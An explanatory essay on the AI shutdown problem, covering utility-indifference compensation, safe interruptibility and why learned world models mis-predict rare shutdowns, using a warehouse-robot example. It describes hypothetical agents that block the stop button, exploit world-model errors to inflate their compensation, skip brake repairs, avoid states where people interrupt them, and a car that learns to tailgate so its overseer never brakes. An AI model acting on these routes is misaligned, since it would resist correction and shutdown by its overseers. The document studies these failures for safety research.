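# Rare shutdown events and uncertainty in learned world models

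## What must an agent predict about its own shutdown?

A planning agent is a program that predicts where each of its options leads and takes the one with the best expected result. Such an agent can have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. An agent that is off achieves nothing, so for almost any goal, the futures in which it keeps running score higher. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied how to remove this reason, a question they called the shutdown problem. One family of proposals adds points to the agent's score to make up for whatever it loses by being shut down. To calculate how many points to add, the agent has to predict what it would have scored by carrying on and what it will score by stopping. If it makes those predictions with a model learned from recorded experience, that experience may include very few shutdowns.

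For example, a warehouse robot might earn one point for each parcel it carries from the shelves to a loading bay. When a supervisor presses a stop button on the wall, the robot should lower its load, engage its brake and shut down.

### States, values and world models

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the robot stands, what it carries, how full its battery is, and whether the button is down. An action is what the robot does next, such as turning left or lowering its fork. A transition is the step from one state to the next. Because floors are slippery and people move around, the same action in the same state can lead to several next states, each with its own probability. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the term "world model" for these pieces together with the agent's observations,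 but excludes rewards. The broader sense that machine-learning researchers often use is more useful here. In that sense, a world model is a learned model that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state, the reward, and whether the episode (one complete run of the task) ends.

The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, writes it in the standard recursive form:

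V(x) = max over a of Σ_y p(x, a, y) · (R(x, y) + γV(y))

For each action a, the agent adds the immediate reward R to the value of each possible next state y, and weights the sum by the probability p of reaching y. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a robot delivers one parcel per step forever and earns one point for each parcel, its state is worth 100 points when γ = 0.99.

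Nobody can write down p for a real warehouse, so the agent has to learn it. In the usual construction, described in the survey *World Models* (2026), a dynamics model predicts how an action changes the state, and many systems add predictors for reward and continuation. DreamerV3, an agent that learns its behaviour from imagined experience, is built this way. According to *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), an encoder compresses the camera image, a sequence model and a dynamics predictor carry the compressed state forward, and separate outputs give the reward and a flag for whether the episode continues. A termination predictor outputs the probability that the episode ends at the current step, and a continuation predictor outputs one minus that probability.

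With these parts the agent can rehearse. It starts from a remembered state, picks an action, takes the model's prediction as the next state, picks another action there, and so on. A sequence of steps imagined in this way is a rollout. The agent then adds up the rewards along it, and *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) has a formula for the sum that makes the effect of an ending plain:

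G_t = r_{t+1} + γ(1 − d_{t+1})G_{t+1}

Here d is 1 if the episode ends at that step and 0 otherwise, so rewards after an ending don't count. In a rollout, the predicted probability of continuing replaces (1 − d). *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the discount factor directly by this probability. Small errors in the probability can have a large effect. If the termination predictor wrongly gives every step a 1 per cent chance of ending, the robot's 100 points shrink to about 50.

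The termination predictor is often a minor component. *Horizon Imagination* (2026) argues for this design, in which a large, general dynamics model can be trained in advance while small reward and termination predictors learn from each new task. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) fits a small network for reward and termination on top of a frozen dynamics model, then freezes that network before training the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions), so any errors it makes about endings persist throughout policy training. The endings in that work are the "game over" of Atari games. A supervisor's stop is different because the warehouse carries on afterwards. A colleague may trip over a parcel left in the aisle, and somebody may switch the robot back on the next day.

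### Chance and ignorance

Suppose one parcel in fifty slips off the fork, whatever the robot does. No amount of further data would let it predict whether the next parcel will slip. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment. Now suppose the robot has never driven on the new upper floor. Its predicted braking distance there may be badly wrong, and ten test drives would largely fix it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. If a model outputs only a probability of 50 per cent, the uncertainty could be of either kind.

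The stop button involves both kinds of uncertainty. Even with decades of logs, a robot could not predict the minute at which the supervisor will press it. A modest number of recorded shutdown transitions (steps in which the robot goes from running to shut down) would probably be enough to show what happens to a half-lowered load after a press, but the robot may not have even that many.

### The compensation

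The idea of compensating an agent for its shutdown goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. Armstrong imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. The obvious move for the AI is to take control of the detonator or the person. To prevent this, Armstrong ties the explosion to a chance event X and changes the AI's utility (its score for a complete course of events) in the worlds where X happens. The change subtracts from each of those worlds' utilities the average utility of all worlds with the same history in which X happens, then adds the average for the worlds with that history in which X does not happen. The two averages now match, so the AI gains nothing by changing the odds of X. The programmers can do this without understanding the original utility function, provided they can access and modify it.

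In Soares and colleagues' three-step model, the agent takes an action, observes whether someone has pressed the shutdown button, then takes a final action. One utility function, U_N, scores normal work, and another, U_S, scores shutting down properly. The simplest combination uses U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S when somebody does. It fails because the two functions can give scores of different sizes, which gives the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the robot expects to deliver 80 more parcels this shift, at one point each. A clean stop scores 10 points and a botched one scores 0, and the robot stops cleanly nine times in ten, so its expected score after a press is 9. If the chance of a press is 10 per cent, the robot can raise its expected score by about seven points by parking a pallet in front of the button. If a clean stop scores enough points,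 the robot instead gains by getting someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues prove a version of both results.

Fixing the scores in advance does not work for long either, because the expected value of normal work can swing wildly while the agent operates. So the agent has to compute the correction as it goes:

If nobody presses: U = U_N

If somebody presses: U = U_S + E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

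E[… | …] is the average over futures in which the condition after the bar holds, given the agent's first action. Futures without a press form the continuing branch, and those with a press form the shutdown branch. The last two terms together are the compensation. E[U_N | not pressed] is the score the robot would have expected if left to work, 80 points in the example, and adding it removes the reason to prevent a press. E[U_S | pressed] is the score the robot expects for shutting down, 9 points, and subtracting it removes the reason to seek a press. With the resulting compensation of 71 points, a clean stop now brings 81 points and a botched one 71. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 80, the same as the expected score for continuing to work.

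Once the button is down, the robot still does better by stopping cleanly, which scores 81 rather than 71. The compensation is fixed by then, and adding a constant to a utility function does not change which action is best. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, starts its account from this fact.

Real agents take more than two actions. Soares and colleagues note that the correction then needs both terms for every partial history, that is, for every point at which the button might be pressed. Holtman's many-step version calculates the compensation when the button is pressed, as the value of continuing from that state under the normal reward function minus the value of continuing under the shutdown reward function. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a similar "corrective reward" and add a condition that is important for learned models. They assume that the agent knows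 the true world model, but say that where its estimate differs from the truth, the calculation must use the agent's estimate. Indifference depends on what the agent itself expects, so the compensation must be calculated from the same beliefs the agent uses to plan.

### Three predictions that are easy to confuse

Thinking about its own shutdown, the robot could be predicting any of these:

- whether someone will press the button, which is a probability;
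- what follows a press, which is a course of events (the fork comes down, the brake holds or slips, the parcel blocks the aisle);
- what that course of events is worth, which is a number of points under U_S.

To calculate the compensation, the agent must predict what would happen after the shutdown button is pressed and how valuable that would be. It must also estimate the value of carrying on, about which it has plenty of data. The calculation is not weighted by the probability of a press. Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before the press are the same whatever that probability is.

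This is awkward for an ordinary world model, because its termination predictor gives only the probability of an ending, and the return formula above drops all reward after d equals 1. A designer who wants E[U_S | pressed] from such a model has to get it another way, for instance by continuing rollouts past the press and training the reward predictor on what happens afterward.

The probability of a press still matters, too. It must not be 0 or 1, because an average over impossible futures is undefined. Armstrong warned of this division by zero and recommended using something like a quantum measurement for X rather than a "probabilistic measure of ignorance", partly so that the odds would stay constant. Holtman ran into the problem in a toy simulation of a car factory, where an agent could foresee with certainty that people were about to press a button that ends the production of petrol cars.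 That left the "not pressed" average undefined, Holtman's simulator filled in a zero, and the agent spent part of its capacity lobbying to delay the press.

Presses can also bias the estimate for the continuing branch in a less obvious way. Estimating E[U_N | not pressed] requires rollouts in which nobody presses. A termination predictor trained on all endings together will end some of those rollouts early because of presses, making the estimate too low, just as the robot's 100 points fell to 50.

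Other versions of the formula require different predictions, which are not obviously easier. Holtman's difference of values avoids the undefined average, but it requires predicting how much reward the robot would get if it kept working after the button was pressed. A robot that always obeys never collects data on that. A note on the Alignment Forum, *indifference utility functions*, conditions both terms on a press and compares the presses that take effect with a small share that do not. Its estimate for continuing therefore depends on failed presses, which are even rarer than presses in general. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) instead builds an emergency stop button by having the agent plan in a deliberately altered world model, then carry out the chosen action in the real world. The altered model is itself machine-learned, so learning errors can still affect the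 plan.

### When use differs from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in an agent's training data and those it encounters in use. Four forms of it are relevant to shutdown.

- New surroundings: the robot learned on a flat floor and now works on ramps, where a stopped robot may roll.
- A changed frequency of presses: testers pressed the button every hour, and in service nobody touches it for months.
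- A new form of the shutdown signal: the warehouse replaces the wall button with a phone app, or a supervisor simply shouts.
- States that the agent reaches because it optimises against its own model: the planner searches for high predicted reward and finds places where the prediction is wrong in its favour.

These changes affect different predictions. Ramps change what happens after a press and perhaps what it is worth. A changed frequency mostly causes errors in the termination predictor, and in theory the compensation still works despite them as long as the probability stays away from 0 and 1. A new signal may mean that the robot does not recognise a press at all and so never switches to U_S.

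When an agent optimises against its model, it causes the shift itself, unlike in the other cases. Holtman warns that a powerful agent with an imperfect model will have an incentive to exploit "the prediction noise in the weak parts of its world model" unless it discounts uncertain predictions. In one of Holtman's examples, an agent builds a device that would sabotage its work only in the imagined shutdown branch. This lowers the term E[U_S | pressed] and so raises the agent's compensation, even if the device works only in the agent's flawed model of physics.

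### What indifference leaves out

Even with perfect predictions, indifference does not guarantee full cooperation with shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that an indifferent agent need not preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown, make sure that it receives the correct instruction, or avoid building other agents that ignore the button. In the warehouse example, suppose that the robot's emergency brake is worn, and that repairing it would take up the time needed for one parcel. With the repair, the robot expects 79 points on either branch. Without it, clean stops fall from nine in ten to one in ten, so E[U_S | pressed] drops from 9 to 1, the compensation rises to 79, and the robot expects 80 on either branch. The robot therefore skips the repair, and it would do so however badly the stop might go, because the compensation offsets any expected loss from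 the stop.

Soares and colleagues found a stranger fault in an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the coin lands heads in every future without a press, so the agent's expected score in those futures rises from 5 to 10.

Holtman disputes how fundamental some of these problems are. Holtman's model places the reward function inside the world, where the agent has to protect it. In a large class of non-hostile worlds, a corrected agent in this model provably meets all the conditions that Soares and colleagues set, including the one about other agents. The proofs concern an agent that predicts perfectly, and Holtman extends them to learning agents only under constraints on the learned model. Carey and Everitt, who cite this work, still conclude that no algorithm so far satisfies every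 criterion. Their own positive result for utility indifference assumes, among other things, that every instruction has a non-zero probability and that the agent is still able to obey when the instruction comes. Even then, it guarantees obedience only "on distribution", meaning for shutdown requests that arise under the agent's policy.

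## Why are shutdowns so rare in the training data?

A warehouse robot can log millions of steps in a year with almost no shutdown transitions. Shutdowns are rare in the data for five separate reasons. People seldom press the shutdown button, recording usually stops when the robot does, and some training methods discard interrupted experience on purpose. An agent that learns only from its own experience also never observes its own end, and a better robot gives people fewer reasons to stop it. The recorded presses are a skewed sample, because people tend to press the button when something has already gone wrong.

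### Few presses in many steps

If nobody presses the button in n steps, the true frequency of presses could be zero or merely low. Suppose each step carries the same chance p of a press, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no press at all is then (1 − p)^n. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5 per cent or more is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A million steps without a press therefore give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3 presses in a million steps. Doctors use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 patients. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* works through a case of 100 patients with no harm among them, which still allows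 a risk of 3 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the steps being independent. A robot that logs ten steps a second reaches a million steps in about 28 hours, or roughly four shifts. Whether anyone presses may depend mostly on who is on duty and how busy the day is, in which case the shift is a better unit than the step. With n = 4, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53 per cent on the share of shifts with a press.

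The bound also covers only how often presses happen. A million steps without a press give no information about whether the brake holds after one. Even if the robot has stopped cleanly in all ten of its recorded shutdowns, the exact formula still allows a botched stop in up to 26 per cent of cases. With 10 points for a clean stop and none for a botched one, E[U_S | pressed] could be anywhere from 7.4 to 10. The compensation also needs an estimate for every state in which somebody might press, and those ten presses each happened in a different situation.

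Some datasets contain many interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with AI coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns. The dataset has more than 229,000 user prompts, so if each prompt opens one turn, there were roughly 10,000 interruptions. But for a planning agent, each time step is an action, and the same sessions contain 2 million tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or running a command), so there is only about one interruption for every 200 actions.

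These users mostly got what they wanted without stopping the agent. They pushed back in words (corrections, rejections or failure reports) in 45.7 per cent of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted. These interruptions also need not be shutdowns, since the user can type a new instruction and the agent carries on. A model could learn a good deal from such data about being halted and redirected, but it is less clear how much it could learn about being switched off.

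### The recording stops with the agent

When the robot's own computer keeps the log, cutting the power also stops the logging. The last entry records the button press and the end of the episode. The log doesn't show whether the load then slides, the brake holds, or someone trips over the parcel. It therefore adds a training example for the termination predictor, but none for the part of the model that should predict what follows a press. Simulated training environments commonly have the same gap, because they reset to a starting state as soon as an episode ends.

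Unless something marks the press of the shutdown button, a log that ends there looks the same as one cut off by a flat battery, a software crash or a full disk.

Whole episodes can go missing in a similar way. The logging tool behind *SWE-chat* links its records to commits, which are a developer's saved sets of code changes. Baumann and colleagues warn that their success ratings, which average 73.2 out of 100, cover only the sessions that the tool captured. If unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 10 per cent of the total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9, and at 30 per cent it would be 51.2. These shares are hypothetical, but they show how much a record can overstate an agent's performance when the sessions that end worst are the least likely to be recorded.

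### Discarding interruptions on purpose

Some researchers reasonably want to keep interruptions out of the training signal, because interruptions can change the task an agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns an average reward of only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

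Their solution leaves the data in place and changes how the agent interprets them. An interruption becomes a temporary, forced change to the agent's own behaviour:

behaviour = θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

Here π is the agent's normal policy and π_INT is the one it must follow while interrupted, such as standing still. I is the degree to which the situation calls for an interruption (in the simplest case, 1 after a press). θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. It starts below 1, so that interruptions cannot block all exploration, and rises towards 1 over time. An agent is safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to behave as though it would not be interrupted again.

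Whether an agent has this property depends on small details of how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If a person forces the robot to do something else next, the maximum is unaffected, and so Q-learning is safely interruptible. A related method called Sarsa uses the next action that the agent really takes, forced or not, and therefore learns the value of a life with interruptions in it. Orseau and Armstrong repair it by having the update draw the next action from the agent's normal policy. Their proofs for both methods require a finite set of states and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often.

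An agent without this protection can stop new interruptions from entering the data by avoiding the state where they happen. In one of their examples, with γ = 0.5, the agent can collect 0.9 per step by staying in one state forever, or 1 per step by moving back and forth between that state and a second one, where people sometimes interrupt it. Without interruptions, the first plan is worth 1.8 and the second is worth 2. Once interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second plan is worth 1.75 or less. The agent then stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it, so it records no further interruptions.

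El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) remove interrupted steps from the training data in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They study several agents learning side by side, each seeing only its own actions. Suppose two robots earn a point when they choose matching actions, and a person keeps forcing one of them to choose differently. The other robot cannot see this and finds only that a good action no longer earns a point. In the paper's method, a signal tells every agent at the end of each step whether anyone was interrupted during it. Each agent then learns only from the steps with no interruption. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that what an agent learns from these steps does not depend on how often people interrupt.

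The proof assumes that an interruption can affect which action an agent takes but, given the state and the actions, doesn't affect the outcome. A real stop button can easily violate this assumption. For example, if a supervisor presses it because the robot has just skidded, the press depends on the outcome. Pruning then deletes the skids, and the remaining data understate how slippery the floor is. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which pruning removes every step into some state, and the agent concludes that it can never reach that state.

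*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short online note that both papers cite, gives a worked example. An agent chooses between option b, worth 1/2, and option a, worth 1/3 on average (leaving out a discount that applies equally to both). Option a leads to two branches, and on one of them a person always interrupts the agent and the training procedure deletes the whole episode. Only the good branch remains in the data, so the estimate for option a doubles to 2/3 and the agent now prefers it, even though it is the option that can lead to an interruption.

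Pruning conflicts with compensation even when it works as intended. A pruned log is suitable for estimating the value of carrying on, E[U_N | not pressed], because no presses cut the work short, but it contains no data for learning E[U_S | pressed]. Pruning also makes the estimated press frequency too low. If a supervisor pressed 20 times in a million steps and the training procedure pruned those steps, the log would show no presses, and the 3/n rule would put the upper bound at 3 in a million. That bound would be wrong because the rule is valid only for a log that would have shown the presses.

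Orseau and Armstrong's method keeps the interrupted steps, so a world model could still learn from them that, for example, a robot standing still on a ramp begins to roll. But the learned value assumes that interruptions never happen and includes no estimate of what a shutdown is worth. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that this isn't enough if somebody switches the robot off at 2 a.m. every day. The robot should then finish or secure its work beforehand, which they say "may require a completely different solution".

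In principle, a designer could avoid this conflict by training the task policy on the pruned log and keeping the interrupted steps in a separate store for the world model, labelled with the same signal that pruning requires. Neither paper proposes this, and neither method needs it, since neither uses compensation. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest the opposite for agents that use neural networks: replaying more often the experiences in which no agent has been interrupted for a long time.

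### An agent cannot record its own end

Even if nobody discarded any data and the recorder never failed, an agent that learns only from its own experience would have no example of its permanent end, because it wouldn't be there to learn from it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyzes what such an agent comes to believe, using AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives the simpler ones more weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture.

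At each step AIXI acts and receives a percept, which is an observation together with a reward. Ordinarily the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to 1. For AIXI's hypotheses they may add up to less. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a)

Here h is the history so far, a the action, ν the hypothesis, and the sum runs over every percept e. If the percept probabilities add up to 0.99, there is a 1 per cent chance that no percept arrives and the agent never acts again. Martin and colleagues prove that treating this outcome as a permanent state with a reward of 0 leaves the agent's choices unchanged. The value of death is therefore set by convention rather than by evidence. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are between 0 and 1, and seeks it if its rewards are all negative.

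Suppose an environment μ carries a 1 per cent chance of death at every step. AIXI's hypotheses include both μ and μ_norm, which is identical except that its percept probabilities are scaled up to total 1, so the agent never dies. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of μ against μ_norm by 0.99, because survival has probability 0.99 under μ and 1 under μ_norm. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then after the agent survives 500 steps the odds are about 150 to 1 in favour of μ_norm, even though it is false.

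By Theorem 10, the ratio of belief in μ to belief in μ_norm never rises while the agent survives, and it falls each time the agent survives a real risk. Only the agent's death could raise the ratio, and the agent does no more updating after that. By Theorem 11, the total expected squared gap between the predictions of the whole mixture of hypotheses and those of μ_norm is finite, so the gap at each step must shrink to zero. The estimated probability of death on the path the agent actually takes therefore also shrinks to zero, however dangerous that path is.

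Both theorems assume that μ_norm is among the agent's hypotheses. Theorem 11 also requires a computable true environment and AIXI's starting weights, which depend on the length of the shortest program that describes each hypothesis. Agents gain false confidence only by surviving, and under a constant risk most are shut down before they gain much. At 1 per cent a step, fewer than one agent in a hundred is still running after 460 steps.

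An agent can keep believing that an action would kill it if it never takes that action. In the cliff example, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps. μ and μ_norm make the same predictions on the safe path, so the agent gets no evidence that would shift its belief from one to the other. Its belief that jumping would kill it therefore comes only from the starting weights, and its experience would not correct that belief if the jump were in fact harmless.

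This is awkward for the compensation, which depends on an average over futures in which the button is pressed. AIXI's estimate of the probability of a press approaches zero without reaching it, so the average stays defined, but the agent's own experience has almost ruled out those futures.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual explanation for the missing probability, which is that the interaction may end at a finite time. Hutter is an author of that paper, but he and Wyeth question whether the missing probability means death in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They argue that some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing predictions, and that no algorithm can identify these in advance, so the missing probability may instead represent total ignorance about what comes next. They know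 of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death.

The interpretation of an ending can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or end the interaction. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. If an ending means no more reward, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If an ending means that the agent doesn't know what follows, a cautious agent assumes the worst reward the environment can give, which here is 1 per step. Action 2 is then worth 4/3 and is the better choice. The two interpretations agree when the worst possible reward is 0.

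Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently, and the argument does not carry over directly to a warehouse robot for several reasons. Somebody usually switches the robot back on, and it can then learn from the jump in its clock and from any load it dropped. Its designers can also train it on records from other robots. Those records alone would not solve the problem for AIXI, since μ and μ_norm can give the same predictions for every other robot and differ only on whether this one can die. A network trained on the pooled logs of a thousand robots normally has no such hypothesis about itself. It learns roughly the frequency of shutdowns in the pool, and its own survival so far is a small part of that data. This protection weakens if the network later trains only on its own recent steps.

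### Better policies, fewer presses

If supervisors press the shutdown button because the robot drops parcels, they will press it less often as the robot learns not to drop them. New shutdown data then become rarer, and the presses already in the log come from an older, clumsier policy that visited different states.

The evidence from coding agents only partly supports this. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions, many of them with its coding agent Claude Code. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog summary, the company's own engineers intervened less as the model improved. But the summary also reports that experienced users interrupt 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Over a similar range of experience, the share of sessions run with every action approved automatically rises from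 about 20 per cent to over 40 per cent.

These figures are compatible because a user who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, while a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt to stop it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often during complex tasks, and people give harder tasks to agents they trust. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same study more cautiously, under a heading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". So better performance probably does reduce presses when the task and supervision stay the same, but warehouses and software firms rarely keep either constant.

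### The presses that people do make

Orseau and Armstrong introduce the button as a way for a person to stop a harmful sequence of actions. The recorded presses are therefore a selected sample. Suppose a stop is clean 19 times in 20 during ordinary driving, but only half the time with a tilting load. If 90 of 100 recorded presses happened with a tilting load, about 55 of the stops were clean. If a clean stop is worth 10 points and any other stop 0, a model that ignores the load will estimate the value of a shutdown at about 5.5 points in every state, although it is 9.5 in ordinary driving.

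A model that takes the load into account can separate the two cases, although it has only ten presses to learn the ordinary one from. It cannot correct for reasons for a press that are missing from the log. If the supervisor pressed because the motor smelled of burning, and the robot has no sensor for smells, the log shows an ordinary state followed by a bad stop. Presses at random moments would break this link between trouble and stopping. Reweighting the existing presses can correct only for the part of the link that the log captures.

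In the lowest-rated sessions in *SWE-chat*, it can be hard to tell whether an interruption was a cause or a result of failure. Baumann and colleagues inspected the 50 sessions with the worst success ratings by hand. Among the most common failures were interruptions that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. Some users may have stopped an agent that was going wrong, while others may have stopped one that was doing fine, and the session then scored badly because it was cut short.

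Selective interruption can also make shutdown look safer than it is. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close that braking might cause a collision. The log therefore contains plenty of harmless braking, but none in that situation. A model trained on it could easily predict that braking is also harmless when a car is close behind. The cars are also learning from the interruptions. Braking slows them both down, and Bob's car learns that Adam never brakes if it follows closely enough.

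## What does a learned model predict for a shutdown it has hardly seen?

A world model trained on a log with very few presses will usually predict that the robot keeps running. That prediction is right on almost every step, so training does little to correct the rare errors. In the shutdown branch, the model can be wrong about whether the episode ends, what happens to the load and the brake, and how many points the stop is worth. The evidence on the first two comes from game endings and robot failures, and the third is so far theoretical.

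### The small cost of always predicting "continue"

Designers usually train a termination predictor with cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the predictor gives less probability to what really happened. If p is the predicted probability that the episode ends at this step, the loss is

−log p if the episode ended

−log(1 − p) if it continued

Training adjusts the network to lower the average of this loss over all recorded steps.

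In a log with 20 presses in a million steps, a predictor that outputs 50 per cent everywhere has an average loss of 0.693. One that ignores the state and always outputs the overall frequency, 0.00002, has a loss of about 0.00024, and a perfect predictor has a loss of 0. Outputting the overall frequency therefore removes 99.97 per cent of the 50 per cent predictor's loss without learning anything about when people press the button. If training uses random batches of 256 steps, only about one batch in 200 contains a press, and the others all push the predicted probability slightly lower. If the log contains no presses, the best-fitting probability is 0, which leaves the compensation's average over shutdown futures undefined.

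A large network can still memorise the 20 presses, but this may not help it predict the 21st. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained world models on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 recorded steps for each. On Amidar, networks with four or more layers brought the training loss close to zero, but the loss on held-out data was lowest at 8 to 12 layers and rose in deeper networks. The held-out loss mostly reflects how well a network predicts the next image, so it is only indirect evidence about how well it predicts endings.

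Missing a shutdown can greatly inflate a rollout's predicted return. Suppose a supervisor will press the button after the robot's next ten steps. At one point per step and γ = 0.99, the robot will earn 9.6 points from normal work. If the predictor gives the press a probability near zero, the rollout continues past it and keeps adding a point per step, for a discounted total of about 100. Even if the predictor gave the press a 30 per cent probability at the right step, the expected return would still be about 73 points. The press takes up only one step, so the predictor can use it to end the rollout only at that step. If the rollout continues, the imagined robot keeps driving, and its later states look like ordinary work.

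This error distorts the estimate for the shutdown branch. If the model predicts that the robot drives on after a press, the rollout contains no clean stop, and the estimate of E[U_S | pressed] is 0 points instead of the true 9. The error does not distort the estimate for the continuing branch, which leaves out presses.

### How current systems handle endings

Kim's main network uses a single output for both the sign of the reward and whether the game has ended. For policy training, Kim instead uses separate reward and termination networks, and keeps them the same for every world model compared. The termination network takes the last four compressed images, recent rewards and an action, and classifies the step as ending the game or not.

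Kim deals with the rarity of endings in two ways during training. Class weights multiply the loss on the rare class, and label smoothing replaces the targets 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme numbers. Class weights have a side effect that matters for planning. If the true chance of an ending is q and each ending counts w times, the output with the lowest loss is

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With q = 0.00002 and w = 50,000, a predictor that cannot distinguish a press from an ordinary step outputs about 50 per cent at every step. A planner that treated this output as a probability would value the robot's 100 points at about 2. The designer has to convert the output p back to a probability, using q = p / (p + w(1 − p)), or use it only to decide whether a step counts as an ending.

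Kim chooses among the trained versions by precision, the share of predicted endings that are real, to keep imagined games from stopping too early. This is sensible for Atari, where a policy that never sees the later stages of a game cannot learn to play them. But precision does not account for real endings that the predictor misses. Recall measures the share of real endings that it catches.

Precision alone is the wrong test for shutdown predictors. Suppose two of them run on a fresh log with 20 presses in a million steps. The first flags two steps, both real presses, so its precision is 100 per cent. The second flags 36 steps, of which 18 are real presses, so its precision is 50 per cent. The first is better by Kim's rule, but it misses 18 of the 20 presses, while the second misses only two. The second's 18 false alarms, if they fall at random, would lower the robot's 100 points by about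 0.2.

Kim's reasoning about rewards supports the same conclusion. Predicting a reward where there is none creates a "delusion" that the agent can exploit, whereas missing a real reward does less damage. With endings, a miss is the more harmful error, because it lets the agent collect reward that does not exist.

An earlier system, described in *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), softened its predictions of endings instead. It controlled a simulated body with 56 joints, and an episode ended after 500 steps or when any part other than the feet touched the floor. The designers added a termination head (an extra output of the world model) to predict endings and trained it with cross-entropy. During training, they could cut off value estimates at the recorded endings. During planning, they had only predicted endings, which were noisy enough to make the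 value estimates unstable.

Their remedy, soft truncation, gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, to a minimum of zero, as the predicted probabilities of an ending add up along a rollout. A single doubtful prediction no longer cancels the rest of the rollout. But soft truncation cannot recover an ending that the head gives almost no probability. The planner simulates only three steps, then adds an estimate of all later reward. If the head misses a fall, that estimate would still include the reward of a body that keeps running.

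Falls were also far more common than shutdowns are. On a task with hurdles, the average training episode lasted about 101 steps with the new controller and 71 with the older method it built on. The example log has 20 presses, an average of one every 50,000 steps. Neither the Atari work nor the humanoid work tests how a termination predictor performs on endings that rare, or on endings caused by a person switching the agent off.

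### One action in each situation

The termination predictor is only part of the problem, because the model must also predict how the outcome depends on what the robot does. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies robot world models that predict success for actions that fail. Proposition 1, in the paper's appendix, concerns what a model can learn from recorded data.

Each record consists of a context x, an action a and an outcome y, which is 1 or 0. A predictor f(x, a) gives a score, and cross-entropy on that score measures how well it fits. Suppose that each context always comes with the same action, so that a = π(x) in every record for some rule π. Then for every predictor f there is another predictor that ignores the action and has exactly the same average loss:

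h(x) = f(x, π(x))

On every record, h(x_i) = f(x_i, π(x_i)) = f(x_i, a_i), so the two predictors give the same output and have the same loss.

Suppose the warehouse robot has braked immediately after every recorded press and has stopped cleanly nine times in ten. A predictor that ignores the robot's action fits this log well. It predicts a 90 per cent chance of a clean stop whether the robot brakes or drives on at full speed.

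The proof doesn't depend on the agent choosing a, so it also applies if a is replaced by the button's position. If each recorded situation comes with only one button position, a predictor that ignores the button can fit the data as well as one that uses it. This condition nearly always holds in real logs, because exact situations hardly ever repeat. For example, the predictor might link stopping to a tilting load, because the load was tilting during most of the recorded presses. It would then expect the robot to keep driving after a press with a level load.

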